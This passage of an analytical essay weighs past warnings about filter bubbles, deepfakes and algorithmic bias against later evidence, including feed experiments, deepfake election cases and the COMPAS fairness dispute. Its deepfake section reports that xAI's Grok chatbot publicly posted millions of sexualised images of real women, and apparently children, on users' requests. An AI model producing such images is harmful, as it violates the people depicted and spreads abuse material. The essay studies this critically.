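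Some evidence does support Pariser. In an experiment that Ro'ee Levy published in 2021, Facebook users agreed to subscribe to news outlets from the other side of politics, and the algorithm then showed them fewer posts from those outlets than from like-minded outlets they had also subscribed to. In another of the Meta studies that Iyer summarises, researchers tracked political news links among 208 million users. Liberal and conservative audiences overlapped less in the links they saw than in the links they could have seen, and less still in the links they clicked. The researchers attributed this to the combination of algorithms and users' own sharing. Political news links made up less than 4 per cent of what people saw, but they are the part of the feed most relevant to a theory about democracy.

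Search engines, Pariser's opening example, personalise less than the BP anecdote suggests. Aniko Hannak and colleagues compared the Google results of 200 people in 2013 and found that personalisation changed 11.7 per cent of results on average, largely because of where people were and whether they were logged in. Ronald Robertson and colleagues recorded what Americans saw and clicked around the 2018 and 2020 elections, and reported in 2023 that people chose more partisan news than Google showed them.

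Researchers who reviewed the evidence have found that the answer depends heavily on a study's method. In 2021, Ludovic Terren and Rosa Borge-Bravo reviewed 55 studies of echo chambers. Nearly all the studies that found clear evidence of them used digital traces, such as records of who retweets whom, and those that found none used surveys. In a 2025 review of 129 studies, David Hartmann and colleagues found a similar split.

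Both kinds of study can be partly right, because someone can be in an echo chamber on Twitter and outside one for the rest of the day. A retweet usually signals agreement, so a map of retweets will show two hostile camps even if everyone in them reads the other side daily. A survey can cover television, work and family, where people meet more disagreement, but it relies on people's memory of their media habits, which is often inaccurate. Pariser's claim was about what reaches the user, so measurements of exposure seem the fairest test of it, and those show a modest filter.

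### Does like-minded material polarise people?

Nyhan and colleagues also tested whether seeing posts from like-minded sources changes people's views. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they ranked all content from those sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen half of 23,377 volunteers. The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. The share of cross-cutting posts rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, because posts from sources with no strong leaning filled much of the space.

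The researchers then compared the two groups on eight measures chosen in advance. These included ideological extremity, belief in false claims and affective polarisation, which means disliking the other party and its supporters. None differed detectably between the groups, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The researchers also estimated 272 effects within subgroups, and none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

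The chronological-feed experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), likewise found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge over three months, although people spent much less time on the platforms. Another experiment, which Iyer also summarises, removed all reshared posts from some volunteers' feeds. Their polarisation did not change detectably either, but they ended up knowing less about the news than the other volunteers.

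Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the study to hold back false claims of voter fraud, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which complicate the findings because the feed used as the normal baseline was unusual for part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent after the election.

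The dispute bears most directly on misinformation. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24 per cent drop and applied throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown 0.591 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78 times as much as the chronological feed, which is still 22 per cent less. This is only a rough guide, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. The emergency changes matter less for the like-minded experiment, where both groups had them, but its volunteers answered the key surveys while Facebook was limiting untrustworthy content more than usual.

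The null results should be treated with caution for other reasons too. The volunteers had been using Facebook for years, and three months of a different feed may not undo the effects. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced like-minded content, and adding more might have a larger effect. Nyhan and colleagues also note that Facebook is a small part of most people's information. Schudson made a similar point to Sunstein in 2001.

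Experiments that expose people to more opposing political views have also had mixed results. Levy's volunteers became a little less hostile to the other party. But when Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users in 2017 to spend a month following an account that reposted the other side's politicians and commentators, Republicans became more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but chance could explain that shift.

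This weakens the case for Sunstein's proposed remedy, which was mainly that political websites should link to their opponents, by law if necessary. Sunstein had looked at sixty political sites and found only nine that did. Powe doubted that such a weak remedy could solve such a serious problem, and asked who would click. When the Facebook volunteers saw more posts from the other side, they became less likely to engage with each one, which suggests that readers might ignore such links.

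### Two experiments on X that did find effects

Two experiments, both run without the platform's cooperation, give strong evidence that feed algorithms affect politics, although by 2025 their influence had seemed small.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025) describes an experiment that changed the tone of people's feeds on X. A browser extension intercepted each user's feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of a typical feed.

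The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, and the feeds changed only in the last seven days. One treatment group saw 91 per cent fewer flagged posts than its control group, and another saw 23 per cent more. Afterwards, participants rated the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with their control groups, people who saw less hostility gave ratings 2.11 points higher, and people who saw more gave ratings 2.48 points lower. Northeastern Global News reports the published effects as about 2 points in each direction.

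The researchers calculate that two degrees is how much American feelings towards the other party cool in about three years. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and from −4.79 to −0.17, so the true effects could be close to zero. Nobody knows how long the effects last. Participants reported changes in anger and sadness in surveys inside the feed, but not in the survey at the end.

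In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. These users were, for example, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

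The asymmetry probably arose because the algorithm changed whom people followed. It led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. Meta's 2023 experiments are therefore less reassuring than many readers thought, because they only tested turning features off. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

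Neither result gives Pariser much support. Piccardi and colleagues varied how hostile the posts were but did not try to vary how many opposing views people saw. The posts they added did match each participant's own politics, so the result fits a worry about angry posts from political allies, which could be a problem even if nobody were cut off from opponents.

Gauthier and colleagues found nearly the opposite of a filter bubble for Democrats. Of the political posts they saw, 9.3 per cent were conservative on the algorithmic feed, compared with 5.4 per cent on the chronological one. For Republicans and independents, the algorithm raised the conservative share from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent, a small change in the direction Pariser predicted. The algorithm also favoured activists from each user's own side. Neither partisanship nor affective polarisation changed. Opinion moved only towards the side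 the algorithm promoted, whereas filter bubbles should move each camp further towards its own side. The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, which could widen the gap between the parties on policy, but the sample was too small to settle that.

Pariser also complained that the companies ranking the news had become its gatekeepers without accepting an editor's duties to the public. The X result supports this complaint much better than it supports his claim about filter bubbles.

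### Has any of this damaged democracy?

Experiments lasting weeks provide little evidence about long-term effects on democracy. The Meta studies found no effect on turnout, respect for election norms or support for political violence, but a democracy could deteriorate over a decade without the change being detectable in any three-month study.

Long-run trends are a crude check on the filter-bubble theory, and they do not fit it well. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation in the United States had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet, such as people over 75. They later compared twelve rich countries over four decades and found that affective polarisation rose fastest in the United States and fell in several others, although the internet spread in all of them. Social media may still have increased polarisation in some places.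 Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Facebook users who left the platform for a few weeks became less polarised on political issues, which suggests that something about using Facebook increases polarisation, even if filter bubbles do not.

### Hostile posts, a harm the warnings missed

Pariser expected feeds to become too pleasant. Facebook's only quick response at the time was the "Like" button, which people were unlikely to press on news of a famine, so *The Filter Bubble* predicts that grim but important subjects will fade from view, a problem it calls the "friendly world syndrome". Sunstein foresaw people growing more extreme by talking with others who already agreed with them. Neither gave much attention to the possibility that companies would rank posts by how strongly people reacted, and that this would give posts expressing contempt for the other side more reach.

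Divisive content did do well on social media. Steve Rathje and colleagues studied 2.7 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress in 2021, and found that each extra word referring to the other side raised the odds of a post being shared by 67 per cent. According to the *Washington Post*, Facebook's ranking from 2017 counted an angry-face reaction as worth five likes. In the Meta experiment, switching from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one cut the uncivil content people saw on Facebook by almost half.

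The scale of this hostility is easy to exaggerate. Uncivil posts were about 3 per cent of what the Facebook volunteers saw. On X, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Ranking for engagement may therefore spread hostility on X mainly by promoting political posts in general. Still, of the ways researchers have tested that feeds might polarise users, exposure to hostile posts has the clearest experimental support, and it could affect even users who see plenty of opposing views.

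### Personalised answers from chatbots

Pariser's description of a filter bubble may fit chatbots better than it fit feeds. A chatbot gives one answer where a search engine gives ten links, it may remember what the user thinks, and nobody else sees the reply. Nikhil Sharma and colleagues tested part of this in 2024 and found that people who looked into a contested topic with a conversational AI search tool asked more one-sided questions than people using ordinary web search. The bias grew when the researchers made the tool agree with the user. This was a short laboratory task with a tool built to take sides, so it shows that the effect is possible but not whether years of ordinary use would narrow what people know.

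### Verdicts on each link

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Software will personalise each person's news | Borne out |
| Algorithms hide opposing views from users (Pariser) | Overstated |
| People could use the internet to surround themselves with like-minded sources (Sunstein) | Borne out |
| Most people will end up in such echo chambers | Overstated |
| Like-minded feeds polarise opinion within months | Not borne out |
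| Like-minded feeds polarise opinion over many years | Open |
| The resulting polarisation damages democracy | Open |
| Chatbots will enclose people in agreeable answers | Open |

Sunstein's warning is easy to judge favourably because he said only that this could happen, and a fifth of Facebook users is enough to show that it can. Pariser's warning is rated "overstated" rather than "not borne out" because Bakshy's and Levy's results both show Facebook's algorithm filtering in the direction he predicted. Someone who gives more weight to the chronological-feed experiment, which did not bring back opponents' posts, could reasonably judge Pariser more harshly.

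## Which of the harms predicted for deepfakes arrived?

Deepfakes, realistic fakes made with machine learning, are named after a Reddit user who opened a forum in November 2017 for putting the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. Early makers mostly trained a program on many pictures of two people until it could redraw one person's face with the other's expression. Another method trained two programs against each other, one to produce fakes and the other to distinguish them from real examples, and used the second program's results to improve the first. A convincing face swap in 2018 could require hundreds of photographs of the victim, while newer generators need one photograph and a written request.

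Chesney and Citron circulated their warning as a draft in 2018. In the published version, *Deep Fakes* (2019), they tried to list every serious harm the technology might do, from fake pornography to fake footage of war crimes. They were sure of some harms and imagined others, so each verdict below depends on how they worded the prediction.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The tools will spread quickly beyond experts | Borne out |
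| People will make fake sex videos, mostly of women | Borne out |
| Criminals will use fakes for theft and extortion | Borne out |
| People will be able to wreck a rival's reputation | Borne out |
| Well-timed fakes will sooner or later tip an election | Open |
| A fake could set off riots or panic | Open |
| Fakes will disrupt relations between states | Overstated |
| Liars will dismiss real recordings as deepfakes | Borne out |
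| That excuse will work | Open |

### Sexual images

Sexual abuse was the least speculative of the predicted harms because it had already begun when Chesney and Citron wrote. They described a Reddit forum, by then closed, that had gathered more than 100,000 users, and a man who had made a video of a former schoolmate from about 380 photos on her social media accounts.

In September 2019, the detection company Deeptrace published the first large count of deepfake videos, *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019). It found 14,678 online, almost double the 7,964 of seven months earlier, and 96 per cent of them were pornographic. All the people identified on the five largest deepfake pornography sites were women, and the videos on four of those sites had 134 million views.

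The 96 per cent figure is approximate. Deeptrace searched only the English-speaking internet. It counted everything on the pornographic sites but covered YouTube mainly through channels devoted to deepfakes, so it probably missed some harmless videos elsewhere. Pornography would still make up most of the total unless Deeptrace missed more than 13,000 of them. Its finding that 99 per cent of the women worked in entertainment is much less reliable. Deeptrace looked up the names in Wikidata, a database that covers well-known people, so it was unlikely to identify a student or an office worker.

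People could already make fake nudes of private individuals quickly and cheaply. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude offered to turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in 30 seconds. Its developers had trained it only on images of women. They withdrew it within days, but copies survived, and one imitator charged $1 a photo.

The largest known outbreak began on 31 December 2025. Users of X could ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter a picture, and its account posted the result publicly. That day Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking Grok to alter pictures of women and children in the same way. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to the *New York Times* investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and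 Thompson, 2026).

Two teams estimated how many of these images were sexual. The *Times* ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model picked out images containing women, the other judged whether they were sexual, and the reporters' team checked a selection by hand. The *Times* concluded that at least 41 per cent of all the posts, or 1.8 million, probably sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65 per cent, and scaled this up to about 3 million out of 4.6 million. The sample also included 101 images that probably showed children, which scales up to about 23,000.

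The estimates of 1.8 and 3 million differ because the two teams counted different things. The Center included men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Sampling error can't explain the gap, since a random sample of 20,000 estimates a share of 65 per cent to within about one percentage point. The Center's figure for children is less certain, because sampling error alone could shift it by about 20 per cent either way and because it depends on guessing ages from pictures.

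Neither estimate separates images of real people who had not consented from images of invented or consenting people. If a tenth of the images in the lower estimate showed real women without their consent, that would still be 180,000 images in nine days. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, although a video takes more work to make than a still image.

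X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January. A week later it said its public Grok account would refuse requests for images of real people in revealing clothing, but users could still privately generate sexual images on Grok's app and website. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations, and the European Commission opened one later that month.

The law covered only part of what had happened. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. But the act defines "intimate" by nudity or sexual acts, which leaves out most bikini pictures. Its rule that platforms must remove reported images within 48 hours took effect only in May 2026. In Britain, a law against creating such images took effect in February 2026, so prosecutors there no longer have to show that anyone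 shared them.

### Fraud, extortion and sabotage

Chesney and Citron also expected criminals to use deepfakes to make money. Ajder and colleagues describe a possible early case from March 2019, when the head of a British energy firm wired $243,000 to a Hungarian account because he thought he recognised his German boss's voice on the phone. Nobody released a recording, so the caller may just have been a good mimic. A clearer case came in early 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call in which all the colleagues he saw were fakes.

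In 2020 Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, judged that deepfakes posed little threat to the stability of healthy financial systems but could harm individual people and companies. The FBI's internet crime report for 2025 counted about 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $900 million out of almost $21 billion in all. These figures are a poor measure of the harm from deepfakes, because they also cover such things as chatbot-written messages, and victims often can't tell whether a voice on the phone was synthetic. Still, both parts of Bateman's judgement look right so far, since the losses are heavy for the people who bear them but far too small to endanger a banking system.

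Extortion with deepfakes arrived much as predicted. Chesney and Citron had imagined blackmail with fake nudes and ransom demands backed by fake footage of a captive. The FBI warned in 2023 that blackmailers were turning ordinary social media photos into explicit ones. In December 2025 it warned that criminals were altering photos to use as "proof of life" in kidnappings that had never happened.

Chesney and Citron also thought people would use deepfakes against rivals at work. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which a school principal in Maryland seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The principal received threats and stopped going to the school. Police found that the recording was fake and charged the school's athletic director, whom the principal had been investigating. Cases like this one prove that the technology can do such damage, which is all Chesney and Citron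 claimed, but nobody knows how common these cases are.

### Elections up to 2024

Many of the warnings about elections were less confident than they sounded. The defence analyst Paul Scharre predicted only an attempt when he wrote in Deeptrace's report that it was "only a matter of time" before somebody used deepfakes to try to manipulate an election. In the same report, Giorgio Patrini, the company's founder, wrote only that the integrity of democracies was at risk without countermeasures. Chesney and Citron went further and predicted that deepfakes would change an election result, but they set no date.

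No deepfake made a visible difference to the American election of 2020, possibly partly because of the countermeasures that Meneses describes. Cruder fakes were more successful in those years. A video of the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words, had more than 6.3 million views on Twitter by July 2019.

People raised the alarm again for 2024, when AI generators were in wide public use. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said that AI was amplifying it. The same month, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. This was the attempt that Scharre had predicted. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that within days the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in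 automated calls. It later fined the man responsible $6 million.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined 78 uses of AI that *WIRED* had collected from 2024 election campaigns around the world. It found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate in California, for instance, had lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a clone of it to greet voters. Another four cases were financial scams that used a politician's likeness. The remaining 35 were deceptive political fakes, which made up 47 per cent of the 74 political cases.

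For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for example by hiring an actor, a voice impersonator or a Photoshop expert. The estimate was never more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that cost had not been holding propagandists back. The hard part is reaching people who will believe a fake, and most of those people already agree with its message. Fakes made without AI were also far more common. In a collection of misinformation about the American election compiled by the News Literacy Project, an educational charity, they outnumbered AI-generated content by seven to one.

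Their evidence has limits. *WIRED* could only collect fakes that somebody had noticed, so its list would miss one that fooled everybody, as would the 2018 bet. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which started earlier, had 133 entries. Kapoor and Narayanan counted each case once, regardless of how many people saw it. They estimated the costs and judged intent themselves, and had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one video, but at that price a thousand versions aimed at different voters would be expensive.

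Slovakia's election in September 2023 comes closest to a case of a deepfake changing the result. Two days before the vote, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging it. Chesney and Citron had feared this timing because it leaves the victim little chance to reply, and a legal ban on campaigning just before the vote made replying even harder. The party lost by about five points after polls had shown a close race. But Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who studied the case, warned against blaming the recording for the result, since Slovak voters had many other reasons to choose as they did.

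### The 2026 midterms

Two years later AI had become an ordinary tool of American campaign advertising. By late May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, had found $19.7 million of spending on ads made or enhanced with AI (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, 2026). Its total was just under $80 million for 164 ads in early September (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026) and at least $137 million for 220 ads by mid-October (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026).

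*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the vote, reports a count by the journalism institute Poynter. The $187 million was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, mainly because that figure was so small, at most about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republicans were the source of 90 per cent of the ads. Winslow's *Study*, an article for TV Tech, reports a projection of $11.6 billion for all political advertising in the 2026 cycle, so the AI ads made up about 1.6 per cent of the projected total.

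Many of these ads were not deepfakes. Some campaigns used AI where they would once have bought stock footage, but others faked performances by real opponents. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, released a realistic ad in which a synthetic version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, delivered some of Talarico's most controversial statements. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that the statements came from real remarks, but that the ad altered some of the wording and left out some context. An outside group, Citizens for Sanity, posted six more AI ads mocking Talarico. In one, PolitiFact reports, he appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist".

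By September, 69 per cent of the ads that the Wesleyan researchers had found carried no notice that AI was involved, and these ads accounted for 78 per cent of the spending. In October the share of ads without a notice was above 70 per cent, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for such notices. No federal law requires a label. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide, counts more than 30 states with some rule on AI in political advertising by June. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026), two of the Wesleyan project's directors, blame the missing labels on this patchwork of state laws.

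There is little sign that the ads changed election results. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, points out that Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. But Talarico's win is weak evidence that the ads had no effect, because Republicans lost heavily in 2026 for many reasons and he might have won by more without the deepfakes.

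The possible counterexample is just as weak. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, lost his primary in May by 10 points after opponents ran a deepfake ad against him. But the race also had more advertising spending than any other House race in history, and a reporter for The Washington Times (2026) called a direct link between the ad and the defeat "quite debatable". To isolate the effect of such ads, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see them.

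Deepfakes did not overwhelm the elections of 2020 and 2024 as feared, but Chesney and Citron's prediction of an election tipped by a deepfake remains open. Experiments on ordinary political ads suggest that the effect on voters would be small. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on about 34,000 people and found that the ads barely changed opinion, whatever their tone or target. But a deepfake could be more persuasive than an attack ad, and a small shift can decide a close race.

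### Unrest and national security

Fakes have been used in war and diplomacy, as Chesney and Citron predicted in *Deep Fakes*, but the two incidents described here caused far less disruption than the paper's more dramatic scenarios. In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Volodymyr Zelensky told soldiers to lay down their arms. The video was clumsy, the government had warned people to expect it, and Zelensky quickly posted a real video to refute it. In 2025 somebody used AI to impersonate the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to three foreign ministers.

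Fake audio may have come closer to causing unrest. In November 2023 a clip circulated in which the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, seemed to belittle the commemoration of Britain's war dead, which fell on the same weekend as a planned large pro-Palestinian march. Khan later said the clip had almost caused serious disorder. Far-right protesters clashed with the police that weekend, but they had been planning to turn out anyway, so the case doesn't settle whether a deepfake can start a riot.

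### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron's most original prediction was the liar's dividend, in which a guilty person dismisses a real recording as a deepfake. They pointed out that teaching the public about deepfakes makes this excuse more believable.

Ajder and colleagues described two cases that occurred within a year of the first draft. In Malaysia, where gay sex is illegal, a sex tape that appeared in June 2019 seemed to show a cabinet minister, Azmin Ali, with another man. The minister and the prime minister called it a deepfake, but foreign experts found no sign of manipulation. In Gabon, the government released a New Year's address by President Ali Bongo, who had been out of sight for months after a stroke. He looked strange, and a politician declared the video a deepfake. A week later, soldiers attempted a coup and cited Bongo's appearance in the video. Forensic analysts found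 no sign of manipulation there either. The Gabonese case involved sincere doubt, which may be as dangerous as lying and is harder to discourage.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether denying a scandal helps a politician in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2024. Participants saw a report of a real politician's scandal, then a response written by the researchers. In some versions the politician said that the story was false and that nobody could know what to believe any more. In others he blamed his opponents for the story and asked his supporters to stand by him. Both kinds of denial won more support than saying nothing or apologising, including some from voters of the other party.

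The denials worked against written reports of a scandal but made little difference when participants watched a video of it. This is a problem for the theory, which predicted that deepfakes would let politicians deny recordings as well as the written reports they had long been denying. However, the experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before anyone with a phone could make a convincing fake video, and such denials should become more plausible as fakes improve.

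Politicians do try to dismiss real material as fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at an airport, although thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told Walker before the midterms that the main harm from AI media would come from bad actors dismissing real material rather than from people falling for fakes. Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment with the fake Obama video supports part of this worry. The video left viewers uncertain more often than it deceived them, and the uncertain viewers trusted news on social media less.

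### Why elections got the attention

Deeptrace's September 2019 report found that almost all deepfakes were pornographic and that the victims were women. It also noted that much of the media attention had gone to democracy and cyberattacks. Its foreword turns quickly to politics too, and calls the cases in Gabon and Malaysia possibly the most powerful evidence of harm to political processes, though experts had found no sign of a deepfake in either.

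Lawmakers and regulators followed the same priorities. The Federal Communications Commission acted within days of the fake Biden call, and Tuquero counts sixteen states that passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns. Some states, including Virginia and California, passed laws against sexual deepfakes as early as 2019, but Congress did not make publishing them a federal crime until 2025, more than seven years after they appeared.

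It was reasonable to worry about elections, because a stolen presidency would harm far more people than any single fake video. On Roache's reasoning, even a small chance of that deserved attention. Less respectable reasons probably mattered too. Elections have dates, which give journalists an occasion to write about them, and legislators can easily imagine themselves as the victims. Women depicted in fake sex videos, however, have good reason to keep quiet about them. Deepfakes are a better example of the misspent ethical attention Nordmann complained about than the examples he gave.

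Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates also help explain why the abuse grew so much faster than the propaganda. A campaign that wants to lie about a few famous opponents can already afford to hire an actor, so cheaper fakes changed little for it. A teenager who wants a nude picture of a classmate would never have paid an expert hundreds of dollars for one, but might well use an app that costs a dollar or nothing.

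Chesney and Citron described sexual abuse at length and expected most victims to be women, so that harm was foreseen but neglected. They said almost nothing about children, though. Of the harms deepfakes have caused, sexual fakes of schoolchildren, often made by other schoolchildren, come closest to being unforeseen. In a 2025 survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a child-protection charity, one in seventeen said that somebody had made a deepfake nude of them.

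## Did algorithms discriminate on the scale that critics feared?

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum warned about biased software in 1996, when most programs still followed hand-written rules. In *Bias in Computer Systems* they called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminated against some people in favour of others. One of their examples was an airline reservation system that listed its owner's flights first, so travel agents booked them more often. They wanted freedom from bias to count as a standard of good software, as reliability does.

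Twenty years later, companies were training programs on records of past decisions. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) asked whether American employment law could deal with the discrimination that resulted. The law's ban on intentional discrimination is hard to apply to a program, which has no intentions. The law also restricts "disparate impact", where a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others, but an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it relates to the job. If a program was trained to predict job performance, the employer can show this almost automatically. Barocas and Selbst concluded that fixing this would take "a wholesale reexamination of the meanings of 'discrimination' and 'fairness.'"

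Cathy O'Neil had read the article before publication and agreed. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, a 2014 post on her blog mathbabe, she wrote that the law was not equipped for the unintentional discrimination she saw emerging in some models and suspected in many more. Her 2016 book, *Weapons of Math Destruction*, warned more broadly about models that are secret, damaging and used on huge numbers of people. One chapter describes a Washington teacher with good reviews who lost her job over a score that nobody could explain to her. O'Neil also thought that prejudiced people can at least change their minds, while a model reproduces past patterns until somebody rebuilds it.

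This warning makes three claims: programs can be biased even if nobody intends it, they treat people worse than the human decision-makers they replace, and the harm is widespread. People often cite evidence for the first claim as if it proved the other two.

### Bias without intent

The most familiar cause is biased records. Suppose drug use is equally common in two neighbourhoods, but the police patrol one twice as much and make 200 drug arrests there against 100 in the other. A program trained on arrests will rate the more heavily patrolled neighbourhood as twice as risky. If the police then patrol where the program recommends, next year's records will seem to confirm that rating. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this in 2016 by running a published predictive policing algorithm on drug arrests in Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate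 of white residents, although the two groups' drug use, estimated from a national survey, was about the same.

A program can also predict the wrong thing. If two patients are equally sick, but one sees doctors every month and costs $10,000 a year while the other can't get time off work and costs $6,000, a program that uses cost to measure illness will rate the second patient as healthier. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this fault in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting the fault would have raised the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

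The program predicted costs about equally well for both races, so a developer who checked only its accuracy would have found nothing wrong. Having it predict a mixture of cost and health, instead of cost alone, removed 84 per cent of the bias on the researchers' measure.

The third cause is unrepresentative data. If 95 of 100 test faces are light-skinned, a program that gets all of those right and guesses at random on the other five will still be 97.5 per cent accurate on average. In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. MIT News reports error rates of 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, while no program misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Two of the programs misclassified nearly half of the women with the darkest skin. The likely explanation is a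 shortage of dark-skinned faces in the training data, since two standard collections of test faces were about 80 and 86 per cent light-skinned. However, Buolamwini and Gebru could not inspect the companies' training data.

The claim that programs can be biased without anyone intending it is therefore correct. It was the easiest of the three claims to prove, because one good example is enough.

### COMPAS and two definitions of fairness

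The best-known accusation of bias concerned COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In 2016, *Machine Bias*, an article by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, compared two people arrested for petty theft in Florida. COMPAS had given a high score to Brisha Borden, a Black teenager, and a low one to Vernon Prater, a white man with a much more serious record. Two years later, Borden faced no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

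Two cases are weak evidence, so the reporters obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports the results, treating any score above "low" as higher risk. COMPAS had rated 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk (45 per cent), compared with 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not reoffend (23 per cent). It made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, giving low scores to 48 per cent of those who reoffended, compared with 28 per cent of Black defendants who reoffended.

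Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant much the same for both races. In ProPublica's own data, 63 per cent of Black defendants with that rating reoffended, as did 59 per cent of white defendants. Other researchers found that the scores were also calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why the two results go together, using an equation that holds for any program of this kind:

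FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, FNR is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk. The equation follows from these definitions. The program correctly flags a fraction p × (1 − FNR) of the group as high-risk, and for each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying the two gives the fraction of the group flagged wrongly, and dividing that by 1 − p, the fraction who do not reoffend, gives FPR.

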